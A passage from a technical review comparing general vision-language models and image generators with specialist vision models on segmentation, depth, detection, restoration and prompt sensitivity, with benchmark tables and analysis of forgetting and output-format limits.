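| DRAM, paintings | 82.5 (Nano Banana 2) | 75.5 (Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok) |
| Manga109, comics | 55.9 (Nano Banana Pro) | 18.0 (SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL-32B) |
| RefCOCO | 70.7 (Nano Banana Pro) | 79.4 (Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok) |
| RefCOCO+ | 60.9 (Nano Banana Pro) | 77.7 (Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok) |
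| RefCOCOg | 72.0 (Nano Banana Pro) | 77.6 (Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok) |

The generators were strongest on queries that need reasoning and on images that don't look like photographs. Google doesn't disclose its training data, so its models may have been trained on similar tasks. But Di and colleagues argue that masks for comics and paintings would make up a tiny part of any likely training mix, which makes those results better evidence of generalisation. On ordinary photographs, the specialists did better. SAMTok had been trained on the three RefCOCO datasets, and the SAM 3 system scored 72.3 on RefCOCOg, almost level with Nano Banana Pro.

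Much of Vision Banana's performance on RefCOCOg seems to come from Nano Banana Pro, the model it was tuned from. By the measure in the Vision Banana table, Nano Banana Pro scored 67.1 and Vision Banana scored 73.8, although the prompts and the sample of images differed. Tuning seems to have made more difference to depth. On NYU, Nano Banana Pro's average error was 12.3 percent, even after Di and colleagues fitted the brightness of its output to the true distances. Vision Banana's was 8.1 percent without that fitting.

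The open editor Qwen-Edit-2511 did much better on depth, with an error of 5.6 percent on NYU, close to the 4.5 percent of the specialist Depth Anything V2. But its developers had included depth estimation in its training, so this result is not evidence that the skill emerges from image generation.

Results varied widely between generators. On Manga109, GPT-Image-2 scored 28.4 and Qwen-Edit-2511 scored 13.0. Seedream-4.5 produced usable depth maps but no usable masks, while Seedream-5.0 produced poor masks and no usable depth maps.

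### Two ways to fail

Di and colleagues traced the worst results to two kinds of failure. In one, the generator doesn't preserve the input. GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5 returned pictures in the right format but redrew the scene, sometimes moving objects and once inventing new designs for bottle caps. If a hydrant has moved, even a clean mask of it is useless, and no decoding program can recover its original position.

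In the other, the generator doesn't follow the instruction. Seedream models often returned a stylised or nearly unchanged copy of the photograph. A clearer prompt can help. In a smaller test, GPT-Image-2's score on RefCOCOg rose from 24.6 to 52.5 when the prompt specified white for the target and black for the rest. Nano Banana 2 scored about 77 either way.

BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Lance, which combine image understanding and generation, failed in this second way on every task and with every prompt. They changed the photograph's colours or contrast but never produced a usable answer. Combining the two abilities in one model evidently isn't enough for it to express its understanding as a mask. A unified model can be trained to do this, as SenseNova-Vision shows. It scores 71.2 on Cityscapes in Jadon and colleagues' comparison, though they don't count that result as zero-shot.

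Some failures may occur because a model estimates a surface's direction correctly but paints it in the wrong colour. Di and colleagues found that no untuned generator could paint accurate surface normals. But when Yang and colleagues worked out which colours two open image editors used for which directions, they measured errors of 17.7 and 20.2 degrees on NYU, close to those of the specialists.

Generators are also slow. Di and colleagues timed the models they could run themselves on one H800 processor:

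| Model | Task | Images per minute | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | Depth | 828 | 3.5 GB |
| Lotus-2 | Depth | 25 | 34 GB |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | Depth | 1.5 | 62 GB |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok | Segmentation | 54 | 19 GB |
| SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL-32B | Segmentation | 2.1 | 73 GB |
| Flux.2-dev | Segmentation | 1.2 | 39 GB |

For depth, the generator was about 550 times slower than the fastest specialist. For segmentation that needs reasoning, the speed gap nearly disappears because the SAM 3 system also has to run a large language model. Di and colleagues could use Nano Banana Pro only over the internet, and it returned about 1.2 masks per minute, including network delays.

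### What open versions reveal

Google hasn't released Vision Banana, but two teams published open models called Open Vision Banana in November 2026. Jadon and colleagues tuned all the transformer weights of FLUX.2 Klein, a 9-billion-parameter image generator, on 2.1 million public examples. Their model scored about 65 on Cityscapes with one painting per photograph. The score rose to 86 when they gave each painted region its correct class, so the shapes were already good and most of the errors were in the choice of colour.

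Whether a model can follow new class colours in the prompt depends heavily on its training. In a small experiment, a model that was always trained with the same colour for each class scored 53.9 with those colours and 7.1 with new ones. It had memorised the colours, such as blue for cars, and ignored the prompt. A model trained with random colours scored 51.0 with new ones.

To correct wrong colours, Jadon and colleagues had the model paint each photograph 20 times with different colour assignments and took a vote for each pixel. This raised the Cityscapes score to 73.9, above Vision Banana's, but required 20 times the computation. The level of agreement between votes also provides something like a confidence score, which lists of boxes lack. In a run with 30 paintings, the 6 percent of pixels with less than 90 percent agreement contained 58 percent of the errors.

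Long lists of categories remain difficult. With the 80 categories of COCO, the model scored 38.7 from single paintings. Its score rose to 62.2 when a language model first narrowed the list to the categories present in each image. Vision Banana also relied on a second model.

Tuning barely changed the 9-billion-parameter model's basic editing score, which went from 3.89 to 3.86. But its pictures matched written prompts less well after tuning, and that score fell from 0.812 to 0.782.

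In a separate paper, *Open Vision Banana*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen-Image-2.1 using one small set of added weights for all tasks. Their model did worse than Vision Banana on every benchmark. In depth estimation, it placed only 49.7 percent of NYU pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Multiplying all the distances in each image by one corrective factor raised this to 92.6 percent, which shows that the model had the shape of the room nearly right but got its size wrong.

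The size also changed with the random noise from which the model started generating. In an earlier version, combining ten pictures generated from each photograph raised the score from 34.8 to 51.6 percent. A user who requests one depth map gets one of these sizes, with no warning that another attempt would give a different one.

Depth and segmentation also competed for the added weights. Between two points in training, the NYU score rose from 40.7 to 49.7 percent while the Cityscapes score fell from 35.5 to 29.8. The shared loss kept falling even as the Cityscapes score got worse. This loss measures error over the whole compressed picture, and a region in the wrong colour may add little to the total, so a loss shared across tasks can hide a decline in one of them.

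### What GenCeption shows about transfer

Wang and colleagues compared the video-based model GenCeption with separately trained copies of itself. This helps to distinguish two kinds of transfer, one from learning to generate videos to learning vision tasks, and the other from one vision task to another.

There is strong evidence that pretraining on generation transfers to other vision tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained networks on the same 7,500 synthetic videos and measured their average depth error on three datasets. V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2 were pretrained to fill in hidden parts of videos, while Wan 2.1, the base of GenCeption, was pretrained to generate videos from text.

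| Network | Parameters | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 0.281 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 0.154 |
| Wan 2.1, small | 1.3 billion | 0.122 |
| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | 0.093 |

The small Wan network beat a similarly sized VideoMAE V2. The Wan model barely learned when Wang and colleagues started from random weights, and it improved as they kept more of the pretrained layers. But the two networks were pretrained on different data, so Wan's advantage may not come entirely from generation.

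Training on three more synthetic datasets lowered the large network's error to 0.071, compared with 0.067 for VGGT-Ω, a specialist model trained on about 3 million videos. GenCeption's depth training used about 8,000 videos, not counting those used earlier to train Wan. GenCeption also has 14 times as many parameters as VGGT-Ω.

The evidence for transfer between vision tasks is much weaker. In the earlier comparison, joint training mostly left results unchanged or made them slightly worse. Results also worsened on other datasets. The depth error on ETH3D rose from 0.037 to 0.044, and the score for segmenting described objects in Ref-DAVIS fell from 76.4 to 75.8. If the joint and separate models trained for the same number of steps, the joint model had less training on each task, which could explain these small declines.

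Foreground segmentation in video was the clear exception. But the joint model also trained on real videos for segmenting described objects, while the data for the other tasks was synthetic. The gain may therefore come from training on real footage rather than from learning the other tasks.

GenCeption also shows that a model can produce its answer as a picture quickly. Image generators usually refine a picture over many steps because many pictures could fit a prompt, but a video has only one correct depth map. Wang and colleagues therefore train the network to turn the compressed video, with no added noise, into the compressed answer in one pass. The large model processes 81 frames in about 10 seconds on one TPU, Google's AI processor. The trade-off is that GenCeption can no longer generate video, whereas Vision Banana keeps its generative ability.

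### Answers that don't fit in a picture

Some answers that aren't pictures can be encoded as pictures. GenCeption represents a camera's position and direction with six numbers per pixel, but a picture has only three colour channels, so Wang and colleagues put the positions in the centre of the frame and the directions around the edge. On one video benchmark, GenCeption's error in the camera's path was 0.062, close to the best specialist model's 0.057.

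Generated pictures work less well when the answer is a list of objects. Yang and colleagues asked untuned image-editing models to paint the objects in COCO images, then drew boxes around the painted shapes. The best model had an average precision of 9.4, against 42.8 for Mask R-CNN, even though the test supplied the correct categories and number of objects. Training would help, but the format also has limits. Jadon and colleagues' model has 32 colours for separate objects, too few for a scene with 91 objects. Because each pixel has one colour, a single picture can't contain both a complete mask of a man and a mask of his shirt.

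An image generator can count objects by painting a red dot on each one. In Di and colleagues' test, Nano Banana 2's counts were off by 7.3 on average, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the number as text, was off by 4.4. Nano Banana 2 made fewer very large errors. However, neighbouring dots can merge, and red packaging can hide them.

To predict the 3D positions of human joints, Wang and colleagues used added tokens that output coordinates instead of pictures, but this harmed training on different tasks together. Di and colleagues suggest painting a dot of a different colour on each joint instead. The dots would show where each joint is in the image, but not how far it is from the camera.

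## What control is lost when every task goes through a prompt?

GPT-Image-2 painted much better masks when the prompt specified the colours to use. In a unified model, the wording of the request is often the only thing a user can adjust. A specialist offers more direct controls:

| What the user wants | Specialist detector | Unified model |
|---|---|---|
| A box that a program can read | Every output is a list of boxes with scores | Ask for a box, then extract it from the text |
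| Fewer missed objects | Lower the score threshold | Reword the request |
| Better detection | Retrain the detector | Fine-tune weights that other tasks also use |

The confidence threshold is the hardest of these controls to replace, because a plain list of boxes has no confidence scores. In return, the user can make requests that a detector with 80 fixed categories can't accept, such as "the glove on the man's left hand".

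### Eight versions of one request

Lu and colleagues tested how much Unified-IO's performance on referring expressions depends on the prompt. They kept the images and descriptions the same and changed only the words and spaces around each description.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Which region does the text "…" describe? (used in training) | 78.9 |
| The same, without spaces round the quotation marks | 76.7 |
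| Which region matches the text "…"? | 77.4 |
| Locate the "…". | 65.6 |
| Which region can be described as "…"? | 64.8 |
| Locate the region described by "…". | 43.2 |
| Where is the "…"? | 41.5 |
| The same, without spaces round the quotation marks | 0.1 |

They suspected the tokenizer, because without a space, a quotation mark can merge with the start of the description, giving the model different tokens for the same words. But removing the spaces lowered the score by only 2.2 points with the training prompt, so this can't be the whole explanation. Unified-IO's VQA examples contained only a question, with no separate instruction. "Where is the hydrant?" has the same form, so the model may have answered it in words instead of location tokens.

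Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with OFA and advised searching a large pool of candidate instructions for the best one. Comparing the candidates requires labelled examples, which partly defeats the purpose of a model that can take on a new task from an instruction alone.

### How much of this has been repaired?

Average scores now depend much less on the prompt. *EPIC-Bench* (2026), a test of locating objects for robots, compares 11 models on a basic prompt and two prompts that add reasoning instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 54.1, 53.7 and 54.1. Only Pelican1.0-VL-72B changed much, falling from 35.8 to 24.4 when told to think step by step.

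Rewording a simple question also changes the answers less. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests eight wordings of a question about an object's colour when the image conflicts with what language would suggest. In the three main models, the answer followed the same source, image or language, as it had with the baseline wording about 94 percent of the time. InternVL-26B was less consistent. It followed the image only 55 to 57 percent of the time when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", and more than 76 percent of the time with the other wordings.

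Larger effects appear when the prompts vary more. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 types of prompt on 10 models, including GPT-4o, and found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions could shift by up to 15 percent. Some prompts were deliberately unhelpful, such as one telling the model to act as a careless student, so the range overstates the risk from ordinary rewording. None of these newer results shows a drop as severe as Unified-IO's fall to 0.1.

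Rewording a prompt can change many answers without changing overall accuracy. If it turns 8 right answers out of 100 into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same although 16 answers have changed. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports this pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers. That percentage matters to a pathologist asking one question about one slide, because the answer may depend on the wording.

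*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measures the same problem in models that judge robots. Each model watches a robot attempt a task and rates its progress from 1 to 5. Engineers can use these ratings to train the robot, which learns the wrong behavior if they are contradictory. The test has 2,390 recordings, with about nine paraphrases of the goal for each. The table gives the percentage of recordings that a model rated as a failure (1 or 2) under one wording and a success (4 or 5) under another. "Action or result" means replacing an instruction such as "put the radish in the bowl" with a description of the outcome, or the reverse.

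| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action or result | Average error in the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 30.0 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.1 | 32.9 | 31.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 19.3 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.3 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 0.91 |
| RoboReward-4B, a dedicated model | 3.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 0.46 |

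These rates are high partly because nine paraphrases give a model's verdict many chances to change. In the last test, a single rewording reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict 10.1 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 4.7 percent and RoboReward-4B's 4.5 percent. By this measure Claude, the best general model, was almost as consistent as the dedicated RoboReward-4B, though its ratings were about twice as far from the correct ones. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. The largest Qwen model's verdicts changed more often than those of the 32-billion-parameter version.

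RoboReward-4B's training on robot recordings seems to have made it steadier, but training on one task can also make a model depend on particular phrases. *Geo3DVQA* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on template questions about aerial images. When GPT-4 reworded the test questions, accuracy fell by about 9 points but stayed well above the original model's.

Sensitivity to wording also affects CLIP-based systems, which choose the region whose features best match a phrase instead of generating text as sequence-to-sequence models do. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) found that prompts with overlapping meanings led one such system to choose different regions in over 55 percent of images. The cause seems to be free-form text input, which a detector with fixed categories doesn't take.

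Users can sometimes mark an object on the image instead of describing it in words. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models on questions about single objects in scenes with an average of 47.7 others of the same kind. Accuracy was about 15.5 points higher on average when the object was marked than when it was described.

### Answers that a program can't use

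A text answer can also be in the wrong form. In late 2025, *GroundingME* (2025) left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 out of its results because their boxes were badly displaced in every coordinate format tested. Newer models have largely overcome this problem. In grounding tests run in September 2026 for *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 87.0.

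Output conventions still vary between models. *HG-Bench* (2026) tests how well models locate handwritten answers on homework pages. It specified one format for every model but still needed a parser that tolerates mistakes, a second attempt after badly formed answers, and a check of whether each model wrote the horizontal or vertical coordinate first. If a program reads the coordinates in the wrong order, a box in the top right corner moves to the bottom left, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

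When the developer knows all the valid answers in advance, the program can make any other answer impossible. OFA does this with a prefix tree, which stores the allowed answers token by token. Suppose that the allowed answers are "fire hydrant", "fire engine" and "bench", and that each word is one token. The tree begins with two branches, "fire" and "bench", and "fire" then splits into "hydrant" and "engine". At each step, the program sets the probability of every token outside the tree to zero and rescales the rest. With made-up probabilities:

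| Written so far | Model's probabilities | After restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | fire 0.5, red 0.4, bench 0.1 | fire 0.83, bench 0.17 |
| fire | hydrant 0.6, engine 0.2, truck 0.2 | hydrant 0.75, engine 0.25 |

"Fire hydrant" therefore gets 0.83 × 0.75 = 0.62, "fire engine" 0.21 and "bench" 0.17. Without the tree, "fire engine" and "bench" were equally likely, at 0.10 each. "Fire engine" is now more likely because the probability of "fire truck", which isn't an allowed label, is shared among the allowed labels that start with "fire". Unified-IO avoids this distortion on classification tasks by scoring every complete label, which takes longer when there are many labels. OFA also applies the tree during fine-tuning, so the model can learn to compensate.

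The tree improved OFA's accuracy by only 0.17 points on VQA, 0.2 on visual entailment and 0.3 on ImageNet, and its F1 by only 0.5 and 0.2 on two language tasks. Fine-tuning had probably already taught the model to write valid labels nearly all the time.

Restricting the output guarantees a valid answer, but the answer can still be wrong. If the photograph shows a hydrant and the list contains only "bench" and "car", the model must choose one of them. Adding "none of the above" may not help. In the pathology tests, accuracy fell sharply when that option replaced one of the others. One system, SlideChat, did about as well with the slide removed, so it was giving valid answers without needing the image. The fine-tuned model in *Geo3DVQA* lost its 9 points even though only 0.09 percent of its answers had format errors.

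An image generator has no list of valid answers to choose from. It can redraw a scene when prompted for a mask, or invent detail when prompted to restore a photograph, and still return a valid image file.

### Do a model's answers and pictures agree?

A user can check one output of a unified model against another only if both draw on the same knowledge. For example, a user might ask the model questions about a scene and then have it draw that scene. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues, 2026) presents XTC-Bench, which was built to measure how far such outputs agree.

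The benchmark has 2,000 photographs and over 31,000 facts about them. For each photograph, other models list the objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as "the hydrant is yellow" and "the man is above the hydrant". A program turns this list into a prompt for drawing the scene and into questions about the original photograph. The tested model does both tasks separately. A language model then scores every fact from 0 to 1, once for the drawing ($g$) and once for the answer ($u$). Over $n$ facts, the agreement is

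$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{f}\left(1 - |g_f - u_f|\right)$$

If the model draws the hydrant yellow but answers that it is red, the agreement on that fact is 0. If it gets the colour wrong both times, the agreement is 1, so a second version of the score multiplies each term by the average of $g$ and $u$.

The "expected" column gives roughly the agreement that would result if every fact were simply right or wrong and success at drawing were unrelated to success at answering.

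| Model | Drawing | Answering | Agreement | Expected if unrelated | Agreement weighted by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.795 | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.64 | 0.623 |
| BAGEL | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.675 | 0.60 | 0.569 |
| MMaDA | 0.265 | 0.380 | 0.630 | 0.56 | 0.144 |
| Show-o2 | 0.465 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.49 | 0.333 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.499 | 0.681 | 0.573 | 0.50 | 0.390 |

Agreement was less than 0.1 above the expected level for every model in the table. Even this small excess may not come from shared knowledge, because some facts are easier than others in both tasks and partial scores also raise agreement. MMaDA, which generates both text and images by diffusion, had higher agreement than most models, but largely because it was wrong both times.

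Much of the disagreement comes from missing objects. The prompts describe 8 to 10 objects on average, and BAGEL's drawings contained a match for only 79 percent of them. Every open model scored at least 0.84 on relations when both objects appeared. A model may therefore encode a fact correctly but fail to draw such a crowded scene. XTC-Bench also doesn't cover boxes or free-form captions. The outputs of separate specialist models can also contradict one another, but nobody expected those models to share knowledge.

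### When updating one skill damages another

In a unified model, any change to the shared weights could affect every task, whereas retraining a specialist detector can't affect a separate captioning model. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Janus-Pro-7B with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

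The first round of training, on Welsh text that the model had barely been able to predict, did not lower its scores on tests of general knowledge, English or image understanding. Two more rounds continued from the weights added in the first, training the model to draw in an anime style and then to predict medical text. The first three columns of numbers are perplexities, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

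| After training on | Welsh | Medical text | General English | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| Welsh | 9.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 47.7 |
| Then anime pictures | 4,634 | 140 | 230 | 47.2 |
| Then medical text | 40.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 47.7 |

Training the model to draw anime ruined its text prediction but lowered its MMLU score by less than a point, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the damage. The last round of training repaired the model's English, but its Welsh only returned to its level before any training. When the order was reversed, with medicine first and Welsh last, general English perplexity reached 1,950 after the anime round, and this time MMLU also fell, to 44.0.

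The anime training had placed no constraint on the text output. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth made the damage about seven times smaller but didn't prevent it. A better remedy was to add a penalty for changing the model's text predictions:

$$L = L_{image} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{new}\,\Vert\,p_{original})$$

The KL term is zero when the new and original models give every next token the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. With this penalty, the model learned the anime style equally well and kept its original abilities. It still lost the Welsh it had learned in an earlier round of training, because the penalty pulls it towards the original model, which was never trained on Welsh. Some older methods use the model from just before the latest round as the reference, and that model would at least have been trained on Welsh. Most of these results come from a single training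 run.

Separate weights also limit the damage. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught four unified models to draw 19 specific subjects, one after another, using 6 to 10 pictures of each. Image understanding fell by an average of 3.6 points in Chameleon, which shares all its weights, and by 2.4 in OmniDiffusion, which also shares its main network. Janus-Pro lost almost nothing. This may be consistent with its collapse in the anime experiment, because its accuracy on multiple-choice tests also changed little there in one of the two orders. BAGEL lost nothing because the training changed only weights that it uses for generation.

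Separating understanding from generation doesn't protect skills of the same kind from one another. After BAGEL learned all 19 subjects, its score for drawing the first had fallen from 0.81 to 0.09. All four models also forgot some of what they learned when trained on seven understanding tasks in turn, with average losses of 4.7 points for BAGEL and 10.4 for Chameleon.

Some apparent forgetting is a change in how the model responds to prompts. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) describes models that were trained on counting and then answered a request for a caption with "There are 2 boots in this image". They could still recognise boots, and they went back to writing captions after training on a more varied task. Something similar may have happened to Janus-Pro in the seven-task sequence. Its score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, dropped to 17.5 after training on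 captions, then recovered almost completely during later tasks.

The safest way to update a model is to leave its weights unchanged. As an alternative to fine-tuning, Wang, Chen and colleagues froze each model and learned a 16-token prompt for each subject. These tokens are vectors found by training, not words a user could type, and learning a new set can't overwrite an old one. Chameleon's pictures scored an average of 0.39 with this method. With fine-tuning, its first subject scored 0.46 immediately afterward but only 0.06 once the model had been fine-tuned on the other 18.

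## Where do specialist models still win, and what does generality cost?

A specialist model can be small and fast because its designers know in advance what kind of answer it will give. Meta's SAM 3 finds every object in an image or short video that matches a phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for each one. It has about 850 million parameters, of which 450 million encode images, 300 million encode text, and 100 million detect and track objects (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025).

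### What SAM 3's design and data provide

SAM 3's detector extends DETR, with 200 query vectors and separate heads that predict the box, the mask and whether the object matches the phrase. The network computes all of these predictions in parallel, so an image with more than 100 objects takes 30 milliseconds on an H200 processor. LocateAnything writes boxes as tokens and would need about 4 seconds for 100 boxes, even at its fastest measured speed, on a slightly older processor.

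A further head estimates whether the phrase applies to the image at all. The score for object $i$ is then a product:

$$P(i \text{ matches}) = P(\text{phrase applies}) \times P(i \text{ matches} \mid \text{phrase applies})$$

Suppose a user asks for parking meters in the hydrant photograph. The hydrant looks a little like one, so its query might score 0.7. If the probability that the image contains a parking meter is 0.1, the final score is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, below the usual threshold of 0.5. Carion and colleagues separated the two judgements because recognising what is in a scene depends on the whole image, while drawing a mask depends mostly on one small part of it.

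This head helped, but the training data mattered much more. The table shows how several changes affected scores on the phrase benchmark SA-Co/Gold. These scores come from shorter training runs and are comparable only within a row.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the head for whether the phrase applies | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| Adding 30 misleading phrases per image | 28.3 | 43.0 |
| Adding automatically labelled images to existing datasets | 23.7 | 32.8 |
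| Adding images checked or corrected by people to existing datasets | 23.7 | 45.5 |

SAM 3's training data includes misleading phrases, which name things that aren't in the image but that an earlier version of the model had marked anyway. Training on them hardly changed the quality of the masks. Nearly all the gain came from the model learning when to return nothing. A general model could learn from the same data, so SAM 3's advantage doesn't come purely from its specialist architecture.

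SAM 3 is also broader than the word "specialist" suggests. It detects, segments and tracks objects, and its developers call it a unified model. They too ran into interference between tasks, because a detector should treat two hydrants as the same kind of thing, while a tracker has to tell them apart from one frame to the next. They gave detection and tracking separate components and froze the shared image encoder before training the tracker.

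SAM 3 gives users controls that a written prompt can't easily provide. They can draw a box around one example of an object and have the model find the rest. On COCO images that contain the requested object, its average precision was 58.8 with a phrase and 76.8 with an example box. The box came from the correct answers, which makes one object in each image easy to find, but it also helps the model find others like it.

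Fine-tuning on a few examples also helps. On RF100-VL, a collection of unusual detection tasks, SAM 3 scored 15.2 before fine-tuning and 36.5 after fine-tuning on ten examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.6 without examples and 9.8 with examples in its prompt.

SAM 3 can't handle long descriptions or questions that need reasoning, and it does poorly on concepts far from its training data, such as aircraft types and medical terms. It even has trouble detecting whether an ordinary phrase applies. When Carion and colleagues used fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models to check this and reject bad masks, the score on SA-Co/Gold rose from 54.0 to 62.3, closing nearly half the gap to the human score of 72.8.

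### Six general systems on 34 capabilities

General systems improved quickly in the year after SAM 3. In September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra and five other general systems with specialists and people on 34 capabilities, using 55 benchmarks. Every system received the same instructions and images. The best general system matched or beat the stronger reference, model or human, on 15 of the 33 capabilities that had a reference.

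The table gives a selection. Astra was the best general system in every row.

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Next best general system | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, F1 | 89.1 | 87.0 | 78.4 (Rex-Omni) |
| Segmentation from descriptions | 81.3 | 70.9 | 77.0 (SAM 3 with a language model) |
| 3D object detection, AP | 17.3 | 13.8 | 16.8 (WildDet3D) |
| Human pose, AP | 75.2 | 52.5 | 83.6 (ViTPose++-L) |
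| Video segmentation | 84.5 | 57.9 | 91.0 (BEE) |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.44 (Depth Anything 3) |
| 3D reconstruction error (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.72 | 0.61 (VGGT) |
| Image restoration, decibels | 17.7 | 17.5 | 30.7 (MIRAGE) |
| Locating things in satellite images | 26.4 | 20.2 | 75.5 (RSRefSeg 2) |
| Microscopy and pathology, F1 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 57.1 (HoVer-NeXt) |

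Rasheed and colleagues concluded that general systems do well when a task depends on meaning, reasoning or whole objects. They do worse when the answer needs exact geometry, faithful pixels, consistency between video frames or rare expert knowledge.

In pathology, Astra could often find and outline a cell nucleus but had trouble naming its type. Yet it scored 86.0 on questions about medicine and medical images, above the best earlier model. A hospital that chose a system by its scores on such questions could badly overestimate how well the system classifies cells.

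Some of the successes are specific to Astra, not shared by general systems as a group. On detection, Claude Fable 5 scored 31.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 46.5, both far below the reference. Astra led the next system by 26.6 points on video segmentation and 22.7 points on human pose.

The depth result needs some caution too. The specialist's distances were off by 44 percent on average (an error of 0.44), while specialists in the earlier comparisons were off by about 5 percent on indoor scenes. The test must have been unusually hard for both models, so the gap between them may be different on ordinary photographs.

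### How many of the references are specialists?

Rasheed and colleagues use "reference model" for either a specialist or the best earlier general model, but their discussion often calls both kinds specialists. For example, they report that all six systems beat the specialist at locating described objects in 3D scenes, but the reference model there is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model. It scored 46.5, while Astra scored 73.8 and people scored 95.0. The reference models for medical questions and for reasoning about satellite images are also general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 respectively.

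The detection reference, Rex-Omni, scored 78.4, which matches its published score on Dense200. It is also a language model that writes boxes as tokens, not a conventional detector, so Astra's win shows a large sequence model beating a small fine-tuned one. The test also used a loose overlap threshold of 0.5. On RefCOCO, Astra's boxes were much less accurate than a fine-tuned model's at stricter thresholds.

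On segmentation, Astra beat SAM 3 paired with Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.3 points. SAM 3 couldn't attempt this test alone because the descriptions require reasoning. In the pairing, the language model proposes short phrases, checks the masks that SAM 3 returns and tries again if they are wrong. In an example from Carion and colleagues, the request was for "the stronger Mario" on a banner with several pixel-art characters. SAM 3 found nothing for "stronger Mario" or "Mario", but "pixel character" produced four masks, and the language model picked the right one. The result therefore mostly compares two general models, Astra and Gemini, with Gemini using SAM 3 to draw the outlines.

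The last eight rows of the table are a fairer test of the case for specialists because their references are vision models that don't write their answers as text. Astra beat only one of the eight, by 17.3 to 16.8, and lost to the other seven, often by a wide margin.

That tally is also inconclusive, because the type of model used for comparison varies with the type of task. Researchers build dedicated networks mainly for tasks with precise outputs, such as depth maps and outlines. For tasks with short text answers, the strongest earlier model is usually a general one. The study's results therefore don't separate the advantage of a dedicated network from the difficulty of producing a precise output as text.

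The output format probably accounts for part of the gap. According to Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, Astra takes in text and images but produces only text. To get a depth map, Rasheed and colleagues had to build one from surfaces and reference distances that Astra listed, or run code that it wrote. The resulting maps captured the layout of a scene but smoothed over its details, as one would expect from this method. Vision Banana, which generates its depth maps as images, had come much closer to Depth Anything 3.

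### Restored pictures with extra bowling pins

When a task required an image, Astra wrote instructions for a separate model, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, which produced the image. Qwen 3.8-Max, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also paired with image models. The scores for generation, editing and restoration therefore measure pairs of models, although a user might see only one interface.

Image restoration means recovering a clean picture from a damaged one, for example by removing blur, noise or darkness. The usual measure, in decibels, compares the result with the original pixel by pixel. For a typical error of $e$ on a scale of 255 brightness levels, it is

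$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{e}$$

Astra and Sunburst's 17.7 decibels correspond to an error of about 33 levels per pixel, and the specialist's 30.7 decibels correspond to about 7. Pixel errors alone can exaggerate the problem, because a picture that is slightly too bright everywhere scores poorly even if everyone would find it acceptable.

The general systems made errors in content as well as brightness. In the restored version of one dark photograph of a bowling alley, four pins became five, more pins appeared on an empty lane, and the lane number and the writing on a banner changed. MIRAGE, the specialist, kept the scene as it was. The general systems' picture looked plausible, so a viewer without the original would have no reason to doubt it. Such errors might not matter in a holiday photograph, but they could cause serious harm in a medical scan or a piece of evidence.

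All the general systems tested on restoration scored between 17.2 and 17.7, so better reasoning about the instruction seems to make little difference. Restoration requires recovering the particular scene in front of the camera, but image generators learn to produce likely pictures.

The developers of most of these systems haven't fully published their designs, so outsiders can't tell how many networks handle a request or whether training included tasks much like the benchmarks. Astra's results show that one interface can give access to a very wide range of vision tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether one set of weights could perform them all.

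### Paying for tools and extra reasoning

General systems can often improve an answer by using more computation. Rasheed and colleagues compared several levels of reasoning effort in Astra and also gave it tools. To count objects, for example, the model could mark each one and then count the marks.

More reasoning brought 3D object detection and 2D spatial reasoning up to the reference level. Segmentation improved at first, then levelled off. The most expensive setting cost up to 13.22 times as much as the lowest, sometimes for only a small gain.

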